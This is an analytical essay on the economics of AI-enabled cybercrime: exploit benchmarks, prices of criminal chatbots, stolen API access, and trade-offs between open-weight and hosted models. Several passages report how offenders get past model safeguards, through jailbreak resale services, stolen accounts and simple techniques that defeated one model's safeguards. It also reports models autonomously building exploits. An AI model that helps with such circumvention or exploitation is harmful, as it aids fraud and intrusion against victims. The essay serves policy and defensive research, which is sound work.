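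In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with 12 thefts from 2026. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had limited to selected users, took $35 million in simulation, $15 million more than the next best model, mainly because it was the only model to exploit all 12 contracts. The others had eight tries at each contract, so paying for more attempts didn't make up for the gap in ability, at least on that scale.

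The contrast was sharper on widely used software. One test covered 41 old flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Mythos Preview gained full control of the program for 21 of them, and no other model did so for any in the same set-up. In a larger test with a two-hour limit, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 of 898 cases, while Opus 4.6, released a few months earlier, did so in 15. Even with free tokens, an offender using Opus 4.6 would have been unable to do most of what Mythos Preview did.

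In an experiment described in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave people hacking challenges and up to eight hours with the best chatbots of August 2025. Almost nobody solved the harder challenges. By April 2026, the agent Claude Code could solve each one in under an hour, and all of them for less than $20 in total, with instructions that required no knowledge of hacking. The price of tokens was not the reason the earlier participants failed.

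Better models can lower the cost of an attack because they often need fewer tokens for the same job. Xiao and colleagues found that the median number of tokens per successful exploit fell by 70 per cent over four generations of Claude models. At the same price per token, a fixed budget would therefore buy 3.4 times as many exploits as six months earlier.

A larger budget can buy a higher success rate. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, ran models three times on each of 39 hacking challenges. The small open-weight model DeepSeek v4 Flash succeeded 76 per cent of the time with a limit of $0.80 per attempt, and 86 per cent with a limit of $2.10. If its price fell by a factor of 2.6, an offender with 80 cents to spend per attempt would get the higher rate. Low token prices don't guarantee a low bill, though. DeepSeek needed about 145 tool calls per attempt, compared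 with 21 for GPT-5.5, and its full run cost $49, compared with $42 for GPT-5.5.

In the same tests, safeguards led Claude Fable 5 to refuse all 117 attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol to refuse 106, while DeepSeek refused none. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by using special access programmes with the safety filters turned off where possible. Most offenders therefore couldn't get the same access to hosted models simply by paying the reported prices.

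### Costs that the simulations leave out

Nobody was defending the systems in these tests, so an agent could try hundreds of things without anyone noticing, blocking or tracing it. Wiz Research and Irregular think the four or five runs needed for their harder challenges would be unlikely to set off alarms, but an offender who uses cheap tokens to make thousands of attempts is much easier to notice.

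Defenders can also set up *honeypots*, decoy systems that look vulnerable. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026) models an attacker with a fixed token budget who decides after each step whether to continue with a system or move to another. If nine out of ten systems are decoys and the agent can't tell them from real ones, each real break-in costs ten times as much, which cancels a tenfold price cut. An agent that recognises decoys would avoid most of that extra cost.

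Smart contracts suit attackers unusually well because an attacker can copy the blockchain, as the researchers did, and practise until the exploit works. Attackers can't practise this way on a company's private network, where a failed attempt may reveal the attack. An exploit that works the first time is worth much more than a description of a flaw, and *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) argues that the price of a finished, reliable exploit won't simply fall to the cost of the inference used to make it.

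After a hack, the thief has to launder the money, and in extortion the victim must first agree to pay. Ransomware gangs already spend little on technology. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates that they spend a few thousand dollars a month on hardware and software, and concludes that these costs aren't decisive. Salaries and the ransomware supplier's cut of about 20 per cent matter more.

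Suppose a gang attacks ten companies and one of them pays $200,000. After the supplier's cut, $160,000 remains, or $16,000 per company attacked. That would pay for more than a thousand of the $13 agent runs on GPT-6.2 Astra, so a gang that attacks large companies has little reason to care what a run costs. If the gang attacks ten small firms instead and one pays $2,000, it has $160 to spend on each after the same cut. That covers 12 agent runs, or eight hours of human work at $20 an hour. The price of a run matters for these attacks, but only if the agent can do nearly all of the work, because one day of human work would use up the budget.

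## What do criminals pay for AI?

The calculations so far have mostly used list prices, but many offenders don't pay them. Some pay far more than the computing is worth for a chatbot that supposedly has no safeguards, while others pay a small fraction of the list price for stolen access. The sellers are part of *crime-as-a-service*, a much older trade in which offenders sell or rent tools, access and labour to each other.

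### Renting instead of building

In *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization* (2015), Thomas, Huang and colleagues illustrate the trade with a spammer who advertises fake designer handbags on Twitter. The spammer buys Twitter accounts from a specialist, who pays other people for internet addresses, phone numbers and workers to solve the puzzles that keep out bots. Another supplier hosts the website, and an affiliate program handles payment and delivery, so each participant needs to be good at only one job.

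Renting also lets an offender start with little money. Blackhole, a package of attacks on web browsers, cost $50 a day or $1,500 a year, and customers didn't have to find browser flaws themselves. The developer paid for that research once and spread the cost over all the customers. The fee also covered the tedious upkeep that Collier and colleagues describe.

In the profit formula, a service replaces most of the fixed cost with a small fee. LabHost, a phishing-kit service that police shut down in April 2024, supplied fake bank websites and the software to run them for an average of $249 a month, according to Europol. At the medium conversion rate, a phisher who built Heiding and colleagues' AI tool would need about 10,200 targets to recover the cost. A phisher who could rent the same tool for $249 would need about 160.

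### Which parts of a crime are for sale?

*Plug and Prey?* (Van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues, 2018) examined how much of this offenders could buy. It sorted 44,060 listings from eight anonymous online markets between 2011 and 2017, and used customer feedback to estimate sales. Sales of tools and services for committing crimes came to at least $8 million, about 93 per cent of it in a category called cash-out. The best sellers in that category were stolen card details and guides to making money, but it also included services that turned bitcoin into cash. Malware brought in about $58,000 in six years.

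The tools were already cheap, with half of the malware listings priced below $5.50, yet there was no surge in buyers. Ransomware was reportedly earning over $1 billion a year by 2016, and most of what a ransomware gang needs seemed to be on sale. Van Wegberg and colleagues argue that if buying these components had been enough, newcomers would have bought far more of them, so other bottlenecks must have remained.

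The researchers found no offers of "customer service", such as staff to guide ransomware victims through a payment. For phone fraud, sellers offered phone lines and lists of numbers, but not people to talk to victims. A model that can hold a conversation therefore gives offenders something they couldn't buy on these markets. However, the markets were designed for one-off anonymous purchases, and some services were sold elsewhere, by subscription or through private contacts.

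### Criminal chatbots cost more than the computing

Sellers began advertising chatbots for criminals within months of ChatGPT's release. *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) searched 13,353 listings on nine underground markets and forums and found 14 paid services by October 2023. It also found 198 free versions on two public websites where anyone can set up a custom chatbot. Of the 212, 93 per cent could write malicious code and 42 per cent could write phishing emails.

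Eight of the paid services charged by the month, from $65 to $199. BadGPT cost $120 a month and ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, for which OpenAI charged at most $2 per million tokens at the time. If a user sent 100 messages a day, and each message and its reply took 1,000 tokens in total, OpenAI would have charged no more than $6 a month, so BadGPT's price was at least 20 times as high.

The other $114 could be what buyers paid for anonymity and missing safeguards. But the free versions also lacked safeguards, so this is unlikely to explain the whole premium. Some buyers probably didn't know about the free versions or couldn't judge what they were getting. The market also wasn't large. Lin and colleagues traced $28,325 in payments to the best-known service, WormGPT, over about two months in 2023. This is unusually good evidence for this market because it comes from payments rather than adverts.

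Asking prices in 2026 cover a wider range. Sellers offered general-purpose models as "hacker AI" for $60 to $700, according to Коммерсантъ's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026), which reports a study by the security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University. CNews' *Начинающим злоумышленникам продают обычные нейросети под видом хакерского ПО* (2026) puts ordinary subscriptions at $20 to $50. At the low end, a service called MessiahGPT was priced at $8 a month, according to Antipov's *ChatGPT для плохих парней* (2026). Professional systems can cost thousands of dollars, according to *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026), a report by the security company Rapid7.

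Computing became much cheaper over the same period. The 100 messages a day that cost up to $6 a month in 2023 would now cost about 90 cents on GPT-6 Luna, a far better model. If prices had followed computing costs, most subscriptions would now cost less than $30. Some do, but many sellers still ask as much as they did in 2023, or more. The products vary too much for an exact comparison, but sellers don't seem to have passed on most of the savings.

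Buyers are probably paying partly for convenience. Getting around a hosted model's safeguards takes repeated effort, and the sellers of a chatbot called Luciferus market it as a way to avoid that work, according to *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026). Some sellers do the work for the buyer. *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (Todd) describes Kriminal, which advertises on the open web with five price tiers and resells access to xAI's hosted model, Grok.

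Fake faces and voices are harder to price. Rapid7 lists face swaps, cloned voices and complete packages for getting past a bank's identity checks, but gives no price range for them. Buyers of the packages are paying more for a working account than for computing. The scam compounds that Gressel and colleagues studied paid $70 to $100 for an identity, enough for 23 to 33 hours of AI speech at OpenAI's price of $0.05 a minute.

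### Stolen access costs less

The cheapest way to use a frontier model is on someone else's account. Resellers sell access through stolen logins, free trial credit obtained with fake accounts, and stolen *API keys*, the codes that let a program use a model and charge it to an account. *Der Schwarzmarkt für KI-Zugänge floriert* (Chavanne, 2026) reports that the identity company Okta saw discounts of 70 to 90 per cent and that one reseller had nearly 900 active users. IT之家's *黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%* (2026) reports that Google's researchers found access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at up to 97 per cent off. Both companies sell security products, and the discounts are advertised ones, so they don't show what buyers paid on average.

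A 97 per cent discount would cut a $200 monthly subscription to $6. Some sellers also promise free replacement login details if the AI company closes the account, so a ban only briefly interrupts their customers' access.

Jet Night, a service that Google believes runs on stolen keys, charges about $60 a month for unlimited use, according to *LLMjacking* (David, 2026). The owners of the keys get the bill. *Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов* (Antipov, 2026) reports a case with half a million requests in eight hours and a bill of almost $1 million.

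The table applies these prices to the cached agent run on GPT-6.2 Astra, assuming that an offender makes 500 runs in a month and that the access works as advertised.

| How the offender pays | Cost of one more run | Cost of 500 runs |
|---|---|---|
| List price | $13.17 | $6,585 |
| 70% discount | $3.95 | $1,976 |
| 90% discount | $1.32 | $659 |
| 97% discount | $0.40 | $198 |
| Unlimited plan at $60 a month | $0 | $60 |

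If the price of a given AI capability falls 5- to 10-fold a year, an offender who pays list price would have to wait 12 to 17 months for the saving that a 90 per cent discount offers immediately. Under an unlimited plan, the offender pays a fixed monthly fee and nothing extra for each run, so a cut in token prices has no effect on whether they make another attempt.

Suppose, as before, that one run in 500 succeeds and brings in $1,500. Over 500 runs, before other costs, the offender loses about $5,100 at list price and $476 with a 70 per cent discount, but gains $841 with a 90 per cent discount. So theft can remove a cost barrier to this kind of hacking. Some hackers already use stolen access. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an autonomous hacking tool that runs on stolen keys and is for sale on criminal forums.

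A discounted stolen account hides the user's identity but doesn't remove the model's safeguards, so the model may still refuse requests for working exploits.

Many people who buy cut-price access to AI aren't otherwise criminals. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 unofficial resellers whose services had been used in 187 academic papers, mostly by researchers in places such as China where some official services aren't available. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes a network of resellers that supplies Chinese customers. The size of this market is therefore a poor measure of criminals' use of AI.

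### Why buyers don't trust the sellers

Cut-price access often isn't what the seller claims. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 models from three of the resellers, using a method that identifies a model from its answers, and 11 failed. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84 per cent through the official service and about 37 per cent through the resellers. A buyer who gets a weaker model at 80 per cent off may not have saved any money.

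Criminal chatbots are at least as risky to buy. Lin and colleagues bought working samples from seven sellers, but three others, including WormGPT's seller, took their money and sent nothing. If three in ten purchases fail, buyers spend an average of about $143 for each working $100 subscription. By March 2024, only four of the nine services the researchers had obtained were still available. Three had stopped because OpenAI retired the models they relied on.

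The Positive Technologies study examined the leaked source code of one "hacker AI". The tool was an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, instructed to pretend that it had no restrictions. It mostly summarised public articles about security, and its advertised features for scanning networks and generating viruses didn't exist. More than 4,000 people had registered, but only about 200 had paid, which suggests that most were wary or unimpressed.

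Fraud can also drive out the better sellers. Suppose a working chatbot is worth $100 a month to a buyer, but half the sellers are frauds. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most $50. An honest seller who needs $60 to cover costs has to leave, while the frauds, who have almost no costs, stay. Buyers then become more suspicious and offer even less. The economist George Akerlof described this process in 1970, with used cars as the example.

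Criminal markets have ways to limit the damage. Thomas and colleagues describe forum reviewers who test new products, and many markets hold the buyer's payment until the goods arrive. But a chatbot is easy to relaunch under another name. Rapid7 found that the "WormGPT" products now on sale share no code with the original, whose creator closed it in 2023. Buyers also can't safely ask many questions. When Lin and colleagues asked one seller what the product could do, the seller became suspicious and refused to deal with them.

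Cheaper inference could help honest sellers survive in this market. If their costs fell from $60 to $40, they could profit even when buyers offered only $50. But it also helps fraudulent sellers, who can now afford to supply a cheap model that gives plausible answers. Buyers may take longer to notice that a product is bad than that it never arrived.

### Will a few suppliers take over?

In *Artificial Intelligence and the New Economics of Cyberattacks*, Garg and Dev argue that AI will concentrate criminal markets in fewer hands. They start with the risk of relying on other criminals. A ransomware attack may need one supplier for phishing, another for malware and a third for dealing with victims, and the attack fails if any of them does. If each supplier is 90 per cent reliable, all three will deliver 73 per cent of the time. A group that uses AI to do two of the jobs itself depends on only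 one outside supplier.

In the second step, suppliers compete for buyers, who prefer the most reliable product. Weaker suppliers lose their customers and either leave the market or join a stronger supplier. Garg and Dev expect that a few large organisations could end up selling complete sets of AI tools and infrastructure to most other gangs.

Their position paper contains no data, but older evidence offers some support. In van Wegberg and colleagues' data, fewer than 10 per cent of sellers earned 80 per cent of the revenue, and the largest took in more than $1.1 million. Resellers of stolen access may also benefit from size, since a seller with thousands of accounts can replace a closed one immediately.

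The argument's weakest assumption is that buyers can recognise the most reliable product. Garg and Dev state this assumption themselves, and the fraud in the market shows how badly it can fail. The first step of the argument also weakens the second, because if AI lets a large supplier do more of the work itself, it lets the supplier's customers do the same, and they may no longer need to buy anything.

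There are signs that some criminals are building their own tools instead of paying for them. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found 32 forum listings about models without safeguards. Twenty advertised applications built on those models, but in the other twelve, skilled users explained how to build one instead of buying it. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of cybercrime forums, found that members began using Claude for programming in large numbers in January 2026. Many also complained that prices for software work were falling and freelance jobs were becoming scarce.

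Some parts of the market could concentrate while others fragment. Anyone can put a new name on a chatbot, so chatbot suppliers have little protection from competitors. Large stocks of stolen accounts and reliable ways to move money are much harder to copy, so if a few suppliers come to dominate, they will more likely be the ones who control these resources than the ones who sell AI tools.

### Do these prices show a cost barrier?

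Falling inference costs don't change the economics of crimes that need only text. An AI subscription can cost as little as $8 a month, and free versions have existed since 2023. Buyers already pay many times what the computing costs, so they aren't waiting for it to get cheaper. Thomas and colleagues report that spammers once paid freelancers $2 to $4 for an English article of 250 to 500 words. In 2023, GPT-4 could write 500 words for about three cents, and Luna can now do it for a thirtieth of a cent. Switching from a freelancer to GPT-4 saved at least $1.97 per article, while all the price cuts since then have saved less than three cents more.

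The prices of stolen access are better evidence that cost matters, at least for offenders who use a lot of AI. Researchers interviewed in Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* list high costs among the barriers that have held criminals back, along with restricted access and little incentive to change tactics. People look for cheaper tokens, as the theory predicts they would if cost were a barrier. But they may also want to hide their identity, replace a banned account or use a model that isn't sold in their country, so a discount alone doesn't show why they buy stolen access.

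Restricting access can sharply raise the prices criminals pay. When Google began to require phone verification, the price of a thousand fraudulent Google accounts rose from about $30 to $500, according to Thomas and colleagues, although sellers later found cheaper sources of phone numbers. For offenders who depend on stolen AI accounts, a similar increase could cancel out a year or more of falling token prices.

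Further cuts in list prices will matter most to offenders who need many agent runs and can't find a reseller they trust. Those who already pay $60 for unlimited use will gain little unless their supplier disappears.

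## Do open-weight models remove the remaining barriers?

Offenders who use a hosted model through a stolen account still depend on the model's developer, which can refuse requests, record the account's activity and close it. Those who download an open-weight model need no account with its developer, which can't see how they use the model or take it back. But they have to find suitable hardware, set up the software and accept a model that is usually less capable than the best available.

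### What monitoring costs an offender

Refusals and account closures both raise the cost of getting a task done. In a simple form,

cost per completed task = (*m* + *bA*) / ((1 − *r*)*s*)

Here *m* is the cost of one attempt, *b* is the chance that the attempt gets the account closed, and *A* is the cost of a replacement account. The model refuses a share *r* of attempts and completes a share *s* of the rest.

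As a hypothetical example, suppose an attempt on a hosted model costs $10. The model refuses half of the attempts and completes 20 per cent of the rest, and one attempt in 20 leads to the loss of a $100 account. An open-weight model costs $4 per attempt and refuses nothing, but completes only 10 per cent of attempts.

| | Cost per completed task | After a tenfold fall in token prices |
|---|---|---|
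| Hosted model | $150 | $60 |
| Hosted model with no refusals or closures | $50 | $5 |
| Open-weight model | $40 | $4 |

The open-weight model is cheaper, even though it is only half as likely as the hosted model to complete a task it accepts. When token prices fall, its advantage grows from about four times cheaper to 15 times cheaper, because users of the hosted model still have to replace accounts and still lose half of all attempts to refusals.

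Monitoring can also raise *p*, the chance of punishment in Becker's formula, because a provider keeps records that police can request. If those records add one percentage point to the chance of a punishment equivalent to $20,000, they raise the offender's expected cost by $200 per campaign. An offender beyond the reach of the police would worry more about losing the account than about being punished.

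How much an offender gains by escaping these barriers depends on the crime. Commercial content filters failed to recognise the romance-baiting conversations that Gressel and colleagues tested, so a hosted model may refuse few of a scammer's requests. Hackers face far more refusals. In tests by Kassianik and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 refused every hacking challenge, while DeepSeek refused none.

Some open-weight models come with safeguards. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques defeated those of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts, but never worked on Claude models with safeguards. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but the comparison matters little for a downloaded model. In its assessment of the earlier GLM-5.2,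 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation notes that users who host a model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well those safeguards resist prompts.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Estimates made during 2026 put the best open-weight models four to eight months behind the frontier. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated company networks. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 matched the best hosted models from four months earlier on the short tasks. On the networks, which require a long chain of steps, it matched a model from almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

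In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the leading models in October on Epoch AI's combined index of hacking benchmarks. Epoch AI had estimated that the gap in general ability had averaged four months since January, so open-weight models may trail further in hacking than in other work. CAISI (2026) estimated in May that another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was about eight months behind overall.

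The most recent result comes from AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. The model did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which dates from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger security measures than AISI's earlier ones. Neither model completed the hardest network.

The same gap in months can matter a lot or a little to an offender. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the previous Kimi model took over an entire simulated network in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best hosted models. If a run on Kimi K3 cost a seventh as much as a run on those models, each success would cost about the same, so cheaper tokens could make up for the lower success rate. But the simulated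 network had no defenders, and on a real one, each extra attempt gives defenders another chance to notice.

On a second test, cheap tokens couldn't have closed the gap between Kimi K3 and the most capable models. Given 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 component, the most capable models gained full control for an average of 20, while Kimi K3 did so for none.

Results on general software work vary just as much. Amazon (2026) released an open-weight model, Ergo, on 1 December and compared it with others, including Large 4 from the French company Mistral. The table shows scores out of 100 on a public coding benchmark, DeepSWE, and on two sets of tasks that Amazon keeps private.

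| Model | Public benchmark | Private software tasks | Private very long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open-weight) | 77.9 | 58.6 | 13.1 |
| Ergo (open-weight) | 74.2 | 65.4 | 20.5 |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | 69.5 | 44.3 | 9.7 |
| Mistral Large 4 (open-weight) | 59.1 | 39.4 | 7.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 75.2 | 78.7 | 72.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.2 | 80.8 | 44.9 |

The best open-weight models appear to match frontier models on the public benchmark but fall far behind on the very long private tasks. Amazon chose those tasks from its own businesses, which may favor Ergo but doesn't explain why hosted models from rival companies did so much better than the open-weight ones. If hacking follows the same pattern, open-weight models will be adequate for short, repetitive jobs such as checking thousands of small programs, but much weaker at a long intrusion into one company.

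Some evidence suggests that open-weight models are improving at long attacks too. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, notes that at the end of 2025 every publicly evaluated model scored zero on the company's benchmark of long attack scenarios. By October 2026, GLM-5.3 had completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

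Most of these comparisons understate what open weights offer an ordinary offender. UK AISI and CAISI turned off the hosted US models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, but those safeguards are on in the public versions. An offender's alternative to Kimi K3.1 Pro is therefore a hosted model that may refuse the job, so for some hacking tasks the best model they can use may already be an open-weight one.

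### What it costs to run one

The largest open-weight models don't fit on a home computer. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed. Even compressed to half a byte each, the parameters take up 1.4 terabytes, more than 40 times the memory of a high-end gaming card.

Ergo is smaller, at 1.1 trillion parameters, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026). In the same compressed form it needs about 550 gigabytes, which fits on a server with eight high-end GPUs. Amazon reports that Ergo takes an average of 14.3 minutes and costs $1.41 per task on the private software tests. The table compares that hosted cost with renting a server, on these assumptions:

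- The server costs $30 an hour, or $21,600 for a 30-day month.
- Ergo runs as fast on it as in Amazon's tests.
- When the server works on 32 tasks at once, each takes twice as long.

| How the offender uses the server | Tasks per month | Cost per task, self-hosted | Cost per task, hosted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented all month, lightly used | 600 | $36.00 | $1.41 |
| Rented only when needed, one task at a time | 600 | $7.15 | $1.41 |
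| Rented all month, moderately used | 15,000 | $1.44 | $1.41 |
| Rented all month, always full | about 48,000 | $0.45 | $1.41 |

Self-hosting saves money only for someone with more than about 500 tasks a day. If an offender also spends 20 hours setting up the software, and that time is worth $20 an hour, setup would add 67 cents per task over 600 tasks and less than a cent over 48,000. The assumed speed may be too high, since Amazon designed Ergo to run well on its own chips.

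An offender with few tasks would therefore be paying for privacy. At 600 tasks a month, renting a server only when needed costs about $3,400 more than using the hosted service. That could be worthwhile for a gang that extorts large companies, but not for someone hoping to make a few hundred dollars from smart contracts. Renting also doesn't give complete privacy, because the server company knows who paid and can close the account, as happened to Collier and colleagues' interviewees.

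Other companies also host open-weight models, so an offender can use one without the set-up and idle hours of running it themselves. Gundlach and colleagues found that open-weight models offered most of the best value at low and middling prices, while closed models did so at high prices. The hosting company can monitor and close an offender's account, but the offender can then move to another company that offers the same model. By contrast, an offender who loses access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra can get it elsewhere only through a reseller.

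Routine fraud needs much less hardware. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer GPU match the performance of frontier models within a year. A scammer who buys a $2,000 gaming card, keeps it for two years and spends $1.80 a day on electricity would pay about $127 per 28 days. The month-long romance-baiting conversation costs 97 cents on GPT-6 Luna, so the card would be cheaper if it could handle more than about 130 conversations at once. That means one reply every 16 seconds, which is probably feasible with a small model if it is good enough at conversation. For this kind of crime, a private model costs about as much as a hosted one, and both cost very little.

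### Restricted now, cheap and uncontrolled later

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because the model could build sophisticated exploits by itself. Five months later, Fasano and colleagues wrote that models with such abilities had become available without meaningful safeguards. The price of a given level of ability also fell during those months.

Suppose a task costs $1,000 on a frontier model that offenders can't use, and the price of a given ability falls 5- to 10-fold a year. If an open-weight model can do the task six months later, it will cost offenders about $320 to $450. After another year it will cost $32 to $89. Offenders would get no benefit from the lower prices without the open-weight model, which would still cost them $1,000 to use for the task if prices hadn't fallen.

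AISI's figures suggest that the price can fall at least that fast. On tasks that both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, and the open-weight GLM-5.2, released four months later, cost $6.12. In a second comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28. But these comparisons leave out every task that the open-weight model sometimes failed, so they describe the cheapest part of an offender's work. AISI also used advertised prices, which may differ from the true cost of computing.

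Epoch AI's researchers tested a more dangerous task in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026). Mozilla publishes security fixes for its Firefox browser before they reach all users. The researchers gave published fixes to GLM-5.3, which worked out the underlying flaws and built working exploits for six Firefox releases at about $1,000 each. A victim had only to load a web page.

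An attacker who earned 50 cents per victim would recover $1,000 from 2,000 people, or one in 100,000 of Firefox's 200 million users. A tenfold price cut would lower the number of victims needed to 200. Even 2,000 isn't much of a barrier to anyone who can bring visitors to a page, so the release of a capable model that anyone can download probably matters more here than any later price cut. The attacker also can't wait for cheaper tokens, because each flaw stops being useful once the update reaches users.

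Developers can try to release a model with less hacking ability. Moonshot AI removed security-related data from two stages of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). On the company's own test of writing exploits, a version trained with the data solved 90.5 per cent of tasks within three attempts, and the release version solved 81 per cent. Nobody had set out to teach the model to hack, and much of its ability seems to come from learning to code, which limits what removing such data can achieve.

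If failures are random, those results imply success rates of about 54 and 43 per cent on a single attempt. An offender would then need 28 per cent more attempts per exploit, and six to eight weeks of falling prices would offset the extra cost. The measure would be more effective if the model now always fails at certain tasks, because retrying them would not help.

### Why offenders still use hosted models

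Despite these advantages, open-weight models don't seem to be most offenders' first choice. Axios reported in July 2026 that hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT. Aaron Walton of the security company Expel said this was because open-weight models still require a lot of technical expertise and computing resources.

The cost of a server supports the point about computing, at least for offenders who need a powerful model for only a few tasks. They can buy unlimited use of a hosted model on the black market for about $60 a month, which is less than three hours on the server costs. Expertise is probably a smaller obstacle than it was, because coding agents can help set up software. An offender can also avoid both problems by paying a company that hosts open-weight models.

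Offenders' preference for hosted models also suggests that refusals and closed accounts don't seriously hinder most of them, because otherwise more would presumably have switched to open-weight models. Many may be using AI for translation, ordinary programming and similar jobs that hosted models rarely refuse. Forum users do complain about refusals, but their complaints don't show how much money or time they lose.

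However, local use is much harder to observe, because a provider can search its records for crime but nobody has records of what people do with a downloaded model. Walton follows hacker forums, where members compare models, but forums would also miss some private use. The report also predates GLM-5.3, the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo, so it describes a choice between hosted models and open-weight models weaker than those now available.

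In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe expects private models to matter a great deal. Saxe thinks that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy, but that private agents could help with many tasks. One person could supervise a team of agents that break into networks and spread through them. AI could then do the work behind a larger share of a crime's cost, but criminals would still have to pay to collect and launder money.

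### The argument about marginal risk

Supporters of open release argue that it should be judged by its *marginal risk*, which is the risk it adds beyond that of the tools criminals already have. For phishing emails, the marginal risk is close to zero, because older open-weight models and free chatbots already write good ones. For hacking, it depends on how much better the new model is than the best one offenders could otherwise use.

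Moonshot AI argues that releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro doesn't extend what AI can do, because the model is less capable at hacking than hosted models that have been public for at least three months. Maier objects that outsiders can't check this comparison, which relies on an internal test. The comparison also covers only the models' capabilities. Marginal risk depends on what offenders can get a model to do, and they can generally get less from a hosted model with safeguards than from an equally capable model without them.

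Comparing each release only with the previous open-weight model has a different weakness. If every release raises losses by 5 per cent, none looks especially harmful, but ten releases together raise losses by 63 per cent. A developer can reply that a competitor would soon have released something similar. If so, its release only brings the harm forward by a few months, though every developer can use the same excuse. And since nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, a developer that underestimates the risk can't correct the mistake.

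Defenders benefit from open weights too. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai argues that small security teams and open-source maintainers need advanced tools, and that a few companies shouldn't control those tools. A company can also run a downloaded model on code, logs and vulnerability reports that it can't send to an outside provider, as eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* notes. AISI uses open weights in its safety research.

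Restricted access can provide some of the same benefits. Fasano and colleagues report that the users selected for Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before criminals had a comparable model. Small teams outside the programme did not have this help, and some of them maintain little-used software that becomes worth attacking when AI is cheap.

Both sides of the argument depend on how quickly defenders can act. Finding a flaw doesn't protect users until they receive a fix, and the Firefox experiment shows that publishing the fix can help attackers in the meantime. Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks while it strengthened the model's safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks is very little time for a small firm to find and update its vulnerable software.

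## If one route is closed, do offenders move to another?

When an AI company closes an offender's account or withholds a powerful model from the public, crime falls only if offenders don't find another way to commit it. Criminologists call this switch *displacement*. A phisher whose messages no longer get past one bank's filters might change the place (customers in another country), the time (a holiday weekend), the target (small firms), the method (phone calls instead of written messages) or the offence (selling fake goods instead of phishing). Someone new can also take up the opportunity, as when one drug dealer replaces another who has gone to prison.

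Crime can also fall outside the area a measure covers, an effect called *diffusion of benefits*. If extra patrols cut burglary on one street, burglars who don't know exactly where the police are may avoid the next street too.

With displacement alone, the net reduction in crime is

*B*(1 − *ds*)

where *B* is the number of crimes that a measure blocks, *d* is the share of blocked attempts that offenders switch to a substitute, and *s* is how often the substitute works compared with the original. Suppose a measure blocks 100 frauds. If offenders switch 60 per cent of their attempts to a method that works half as often, 30 frauds come back and the net reduction is 70. A more capable substitute raises *s*, while a cheaper one can raise *d*.

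### Burglary and other offline crime

In *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder or riskier, such as stronger locks. Across 574 checks for side effects, they found displacement (crime shifting elsewhere or taking another form) in 26 per cent and diffusion of benefits (crime also falling beyond the measure's target) in 27 per cent. In the 13 evaluations with enough data to measure the size of the effect, displacement offset only part of the gain where it occurred. Later reviews that pooled results from policing experiments also found diffusion at least as likely as displacement.

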